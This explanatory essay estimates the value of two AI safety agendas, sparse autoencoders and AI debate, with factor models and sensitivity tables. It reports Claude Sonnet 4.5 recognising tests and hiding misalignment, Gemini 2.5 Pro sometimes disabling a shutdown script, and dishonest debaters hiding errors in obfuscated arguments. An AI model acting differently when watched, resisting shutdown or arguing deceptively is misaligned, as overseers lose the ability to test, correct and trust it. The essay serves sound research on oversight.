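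The first evaluation, of sparse autoencoders, uses only what people knew at the start of 2024, so we can compare its estimate with what happened next. The second, of debate, uses what people know as of December 2026, and nobody yet knows how that agenda will turn out.

### Sparse autoencoders at the start of 2024

A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, one for each neuron. It is hard to interpret one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept as a combination of neurons. This works because only a few concepts matter for any one piece of text.

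A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate the concepts again. It approximates the activity x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction d is a feature, which researchers hope will match one concept. Each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises this quantity:

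‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The first part is the squared difference between the real activity and x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second part penalises active features, so most of them stay at zero. If λ is 0.1, a reconstruction with a squared error of 0.3 that uses three features with a total activity of 4 scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7. One with a squared error of 0.05 that uses 50 features with a total activity of 12 scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.25. Training minimises this score, so it favours the first reconstruction, which is less accurate but much easier to read.

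Researchers then have to find out what the features mean. They show a language model some texts that activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature. The language model then uses this description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the first five features from one layer as examples. The feature described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and the five scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

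#### The evidence so far

The early results were impressive. Bricken and colleagues used an SAE to split the activity of a one-layer model's 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature was active. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the first model's Arabic feature. This suggests the SAE had found something real about how such models represent text.

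But the model was tiny, and Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory simple measure of whether an SAE was working. Cunningham and colleagues used larger models and found that their features scored better than neurons, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The comparison covered only ways of splitting up a network's activity, so it didn't show whether SAEs were better than other tools at a practical job, such as detecting deception.

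#### Nineteen uses and a critique

By April 2022, Neel Nanda had collected 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce existential risk in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. For example, researchers could audit a model before release, look for deception, or check that a model gives the right answers for the right reasons. Regulators could require such audits. Companies might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's models. A small discussion group rated the general benefit to other alignment research highest and auditing for deception second, though Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

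The agenda could succeed even if most of its 19 uses failed, but the uses are not independent. Many of them require the tools to give an accurate picture of a large model that may be deceptive. If the tools can't do that, most of the uses fail together.

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël argued against most of the list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The most general objection was that there is probably a better way to do anything someone wants to do with interpretability. For example, a company that discovered deception in one of its models would probably have found it through ordinary prompting.

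Charbel-Raphaël also objected to "enumerative safety", the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones, arguing that features are not dangerous by themselves. A feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of harmless parts, such as knowledge of the date and the user's needs, and removing them would make the model less useful. A model could also be willing to deceive without thinking about deception when it is inspected.

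Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. Nanda later said he largely agreed. Their point is a good reason to include a high value for the benefit, but it applies to almost any basic research, so it can't show that SAEs deserve more money than something else.

#### The estimate

An SAE agenda had a long way to go in early 2024. Charbel-Raphaël cited a scale of eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and thought the field had reached level two. But many people expected powerful AI to be at least a decade away. A middle value of 0.2 seems reasonable for the probability that the agenda delivers in time.

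Applicability looks better, at 0.7. The method requires a neural network whose internal activity somebody can record, and a company can record its own model's activity whatever form the model's reasoning takes.

For counterfactual use, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that developers would adopt a working tool and a 0.4 chance that no other tool or team would have done the same job. Multiplying these gives 0.2. The 0.4 can't be much higher, because the subject was already crowded. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at one training programme were on interpretability.

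The risk removed is 1 percentage point in the middle case. It could be 3 if people could reliably expose a deceptive model before release, or 0.2 if Charbel-Raphaël is right about enumerative safety. Partial success gets 0.01 points, since researchers could use some features to investigate strange behaviour without having all of them. The spillover cost is 0.005 points, which corresponds to bringing dangerous AI forward by three days at 0.05 points a month. (A few inventors of new architectures had already cited interpretability research.)

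The last two columns show the total when one factor changes and the others keep their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Total at low value | Total at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered in time (T) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Applies to the AI built (A) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| Counterfactual use (U) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.061 |
| Risk removed (R) | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.011 | 0.089 |
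| Partial success (P) | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| Spillover cost (S) | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

The middle values give 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.033 percentage points, or about 3 chances in 10,000. Varying the estimate of risk removed changes the total most, from 0.011 to 0.089. Delivery in time has the second-largest effect and counterfactual use the third.

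### What happened to sparse autoencoders

The method scaled up quickly. In 2024, Anthropic applied it to a large commercial model and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned this feature up, the model brought up the bridge in all its answers. Other groups improved the design, and mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it could reconstruct a model's activity with few active features.

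In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the negative results that led it to give SAEs lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They tested this by using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with types of jailbreak absent from the detector's training data. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in that data.

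The main competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. It takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, with weights that researchers fit to labelled examples.

| Detector | Training data | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit it | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted it | Clearly worse |

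Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the reconstruction had lost useful information. The team's one success was using SAE features to find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which they then removed.

The team would not have changed its priorities because of one task, but other groups had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks, some with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, and found no overall advantage over simple methods (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*). In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say that promising results misled them several times, then disappeared once they found a strong rival method. Other researchers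 found that prompting a model steered it towards a concept better than turning up an SAE feature.

#### Proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team says it learned little about the value of SAEs in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, because nobody could say what a given improvement in reconstruction was good for. The team therefore now starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, and chooses a proxy task measurable on current models. Success on a good proxy task would make researchers believe they had moved closer to the North Star.

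A proxy task can still be about understanding. For example, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to discover it. The team warns that researchers can also overfit to a proxy.

The team's best example of success is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognised when it was being tested. The model had shown no misalignment in existing tests, but when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Charbel-Raphaël's general objection looks too strong here, since the behavioural tests had failed and an internal tool partly repaired them. But SAEs did no better than simple steering vectors at this task.

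Pragmatic researchers may use no interpretability at all. When the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, it just read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Because its methods can change from one project to the next, the pragmatic agenda is more robust but harder to evaluate as a single agenda.

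#### Those who disagreed

Some researchers defended SAEs for a different use, discovering unknown concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in the negative studies, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, steer or remove. SAEs have done better when the concept is unknown, for example when researchers ask what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it does addition. A linear probe can't answer such questions because researchers have to choose its concept first. The DeepMind team largely agrees and still considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovery.

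Others wanted to keep the original ambition. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares full understanding to using a software debugger, and the alternative to adding print statements and guessing. Gao expects deep explanations to remain useful when AI changes, or at least to give warning before a method fails. He also disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though in models it had trained to be easy to interpret. He says every existing technique still scores zero on the field's strictest measures.

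One critic in the discussion doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because an AI absorbs much of the world's detail, and a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else to be sure of any one answer about it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda also thinks the most ambitious version of the agenda is probably dead. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the opposite complaint, arguing that a field that rewards both understanding and better scores ends up prioritizing scores.

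#### The position in 2026

SAEs remain popular, but results from 2026 have not removed the doubts about them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right features, and much of the field had been working to improve reconstruction.

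In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that many apparent disagreements arise because studies use different tasks and compare SAEs with different alternatives. In one benchmark for steering a model towards a chosen language, a simple method scored 84.5 when applied directly to the model's activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite evidence that some standard interpretability scores are about as high for randomised models as for trained ones.

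A revised estimate might use 0.05 for delivery in time, 0.8 for applicability, 0.1 for counterfactual use and 0.5 points for the risk removed. The main term is then 0.002 points. If partial success now adds 0.015 points because SAEs help with discovery, and spillovers subtract 0.003, the total is 0.014, nearly all of it from partial success.

#### Which question would have helped?

By asking about use, an evaluator would have found the weakness early, as long as they compared SAEs with the simplest tool for the same job. Researchers had been using linear probes on language models for years, so someone could have run the comparison in early 2024. If it had shown that probes do the job just as well, the evaluator might have lowered the estimated chance that nothing else would have done the job from 0.4 to 0.1. That would have reduced counterfactual use from 0.2 to 0.05 and the total from 0.033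 to 0.012.

Asking what half of the agenda was worth would also have helped. That question leads to much the same test that Smith and colleagues eventually ran, which was whether anyone could do something new with existing SAEs.

Questions about timing and applicability would have been falsely reassuring, because SAEs scaled to leading models within months and developers kept building the kind of AI that SAEs work on. The spillover question was irrelevant to the problem. Asking how much risk SAEs would remove led directly to enumerative safety, which people could argue about but not test.

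The amount of risk removed ranked first in the sensitivity analysis, but the third-ranked factor was the better one to investigate. An evaluator should consider how easily a factor can be tested as well as how much it changes the total. The choice of test also matters, because a comparison on known concepts would have shown that SAEs were poor detectors but not that they were useful for discovery.

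### Debate at the end of 2026

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge who knows less than either of them. Developers reward the side that the judge picks, so each debater learns to find the flaws in the other's case. Suppose one debater says a large program is safe to run. The other points to a line that sends passwords to a stranger, and the judge only has to understand that line. Researchers hope that honest arguments win because false ones contain flaws that an equally able opponent can point out.

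#### The theory

The theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time, working alone, can solve only fairly easy problems. If one adviser supplies a proof, the judge can check answers to problems in a larger class, called NP. With two competing advisers who play perfectly, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. That class covers everything a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes, and most experts think it is far larger than NP.

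A game such as chess shows why. To check that White can force a win in ten moves, with 30 options at each move, a judge might have to examine 30¹⁰ lines of play, or about 590 trillion. In a debate, one side plays White and the other plays Black. The judge looks only at the single line of ten moves they produce, and if both sides play perfectly, its result shows whether White can force the win.

Real AI systems don't play perfectly. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) recounts, the 2018 protocol by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues works for debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes pointed out that without it, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many steps, only one of which is wrong, and neither side can feasibly find out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. With 100 steps, an honest opponent who has to guess the wrong one succeeds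 1% of the time.

A 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate works for debaters with limited computing power, but on a narrower class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers a broader class by having the opponent estimate the probability that each step is right, rather than name the bad step. If one step in 100 is wrong and nobody can tell which, 99% is a fair estimate for each. The dishonest debater gains only by showing that particular estimates are wrong, which requires knowing where the error is. If the debater hides the error again in the next round, the estimate is off by at most 1/q² in a simple case with q steps, which is 1 in 10,000 here.

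A conclusion that needs all 100 steps to be right can easily be false even if each step has a 99% chance of being right. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be "stable", which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument with several independent lines of evidence might be stable, while a long chain of deductions might not. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* identifies stability with a mathematical measure called fractional block sensitivity. It also offers a protocol that it calls instance-optimal, meaning roughly that no other protocol would do much better on any particular problem. It is still unclear how many of the arguments that matter for AI safety are stable.

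#### From theory to a safe system

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what else an argument for safety would need. It rests on four claims:

1. The AI has become good at the debate game.
2. An AI that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest while people are using it, because training continues.
4. People use it where some errors are tolerable.

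Each claim has gaps. For example, the first requires "exploration guarantees", reasons to believe that the AI tried enough strategies in training and did not hold back. The second requires a way to handle obfuscated arguments and people who judge well. The fourth limits what debate could achieve, because an assistant that gives one dishonest answer in 10,000 may be acceptable for writing software but not for controlling weapons.

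The list makes debate unusually easy to evaluate. UK AISI plans to turn the gaps into separate problems for specialists, such as theoretical computer scientists, who don't currently work on alignment. If this works, much of the research can happen in parallel, which improves its chance of finishing in time.

#### The experiments

Early experiments tested an easy case, in which the judge merely lacks information. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive also helped judges find the truth, according to the paper's abstract. But these debaters could quote the story to prove a point. Another 2024 study tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge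 is weaker rather than less informed. It found that debate had smaller gains over "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer.

Two studies reached different results on whether debate helps weak AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate gave a weaker judge a more accurate signal for rewarding a stronger model than consultancy or just seeing the answer did, in subjects where researchers can verify the right answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries, chosen so that judges would not already know the answers. Debate improved people's judgements, especially when they were initially less confident. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gains in most settings, and the effects ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy.

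The results for AI judges matter more in practice, because people can't judge enough debates to train a large model. A million debates at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work by one person. Developers would have to rely mostly on AI judges and have people check a small sample. Debate seems to help AI judges in subjects where the answers can be verified, but developers need it least in those subjects.

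#### The estimate

The shorter timeline has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for arrival in two, four and eight years. Debate's chances of being completed by those dates are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 respectively, so its overall chance of being delivered in time is about 0.2.

Debate gets 0.8 for applicability. It needs AI systems whose arguments the judge can follow, but it doesn't need readable internal activity or faithful written reasoning, so outsiders could use it without special access.

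Counterfactual use is again 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but for a different reason. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that developers already use a similar method to train models in mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Developers could therefore plausibly adopt the agenda's output, but they might have invented much of it anyway.

The risk removed is 1 point in the middle case and just 2 at the high end, because the safety case covers only uses that can tolerate errors. Partial success, such as better reward signals in a few subjects, is worth 0.01 points.

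The spillover harm is higher than for SAEs because a method that lets a weak judge reward a stronger model is what a capability team wants when it runs out of answers it can check. At 0.05 points a month, the middle value of 0.01 points corresponds to six days of acceleration, and the high value to 36 days.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Total at low value | Total at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
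| Delivered in time (T) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.080 |
| Applies to the AI built (A) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Counterfactual use (U) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| Risk removed (R) | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Partial success (P) | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.052 |
| Spillover cost (S) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.041 | −0.018 |

With every factor at its middle value, the total is 0.032 points. The total depends most on whether the work is delivered in time, and only the harm from spillovers can make it negative by itself. With the other factors at their middle values, work on debate does net harm if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than about 25 days.

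A funder could test part of the first factor quite cheaply by repeating the experiments on unfamiliar discoveries with AI judges of several strengths and with trained judges. If none of the judges benefit, the chance of delivery in time might fall to 0.05 and the total to 0.008. If training fixes the problem, the chance might rise to 0.3 and the total to 0.048. Another theorem about stable arguments, even a good one, might not reduce this uncertainty.

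### Reading the estimates

The two middle figures, 0.033 and 0.032, are almost identical, and someone who saw only those might conclude that the two agendas were equally good bets when each was evaluated. The rest of the distribution shows otherwise. Suppose each factor independently has a 25% chance of taking its low value, 50% of its middle value and 25% of its high value. There are 729 combinations, and weighting them by their probabilities gives these results:

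| Result, in percentage points of risk | SAEs, early 2024 | Debate, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All factors at their middle values | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Average over all combinations | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Chance that the total is below zero | 12% | 20% |
| Chance that the total is above 0.1 | 12% | 10% |
| Every factor at its worst value | −0.028 | −0.058 |
| Every factor at its best value | 0.57 | 0.41 |

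For SAEs, the average is over 40% higher than the middle figure because the high values are further from the middle figure than the low values are. More than half of the average main term comes from the 25% of cases in which SAEs would remove 3 points of risk. An evaluator who doesn't believe in those cases should use a much lower average, even if the middle figure stays the same.

The best and worst totals are poor guides to what to expect. If the factors are independent, the chance that all six take their best values is 1 in 4,096. But they are probably connected. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, for example, might give debate a high chance of working but believe there is less risk for it to remove. These two changes partly cancel out, which narrows the range. The link between how well a method works and whether developers adopt it widens the range. Testing a few such combinations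 is useful in addition to changing one factor at a time.

The range describes the evaluator's uncertainty, not a measured error. If the low and high values are too close together, the resulting range will be too narrow, and the evaluator can't detect this from the arithmetic. A simple check is to ask a supporter and a critic of the agenda for their middle values. If either falls outside the range, the range should be wider.

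If a funder compared only debate's middle estimate with a safe alternative worth 0.02 points, debate would look better. The full estimate also includes a one-in-five chance of harm and identifies a test of AI judges that might reverse the decision. A useful summary would be "about 0.03 points, with a 20% chance of being harmful, depending mostly on whether debate can help AI judges in time". A funder who read this could pay for the test first and then decide whether to spend the rest of the money.
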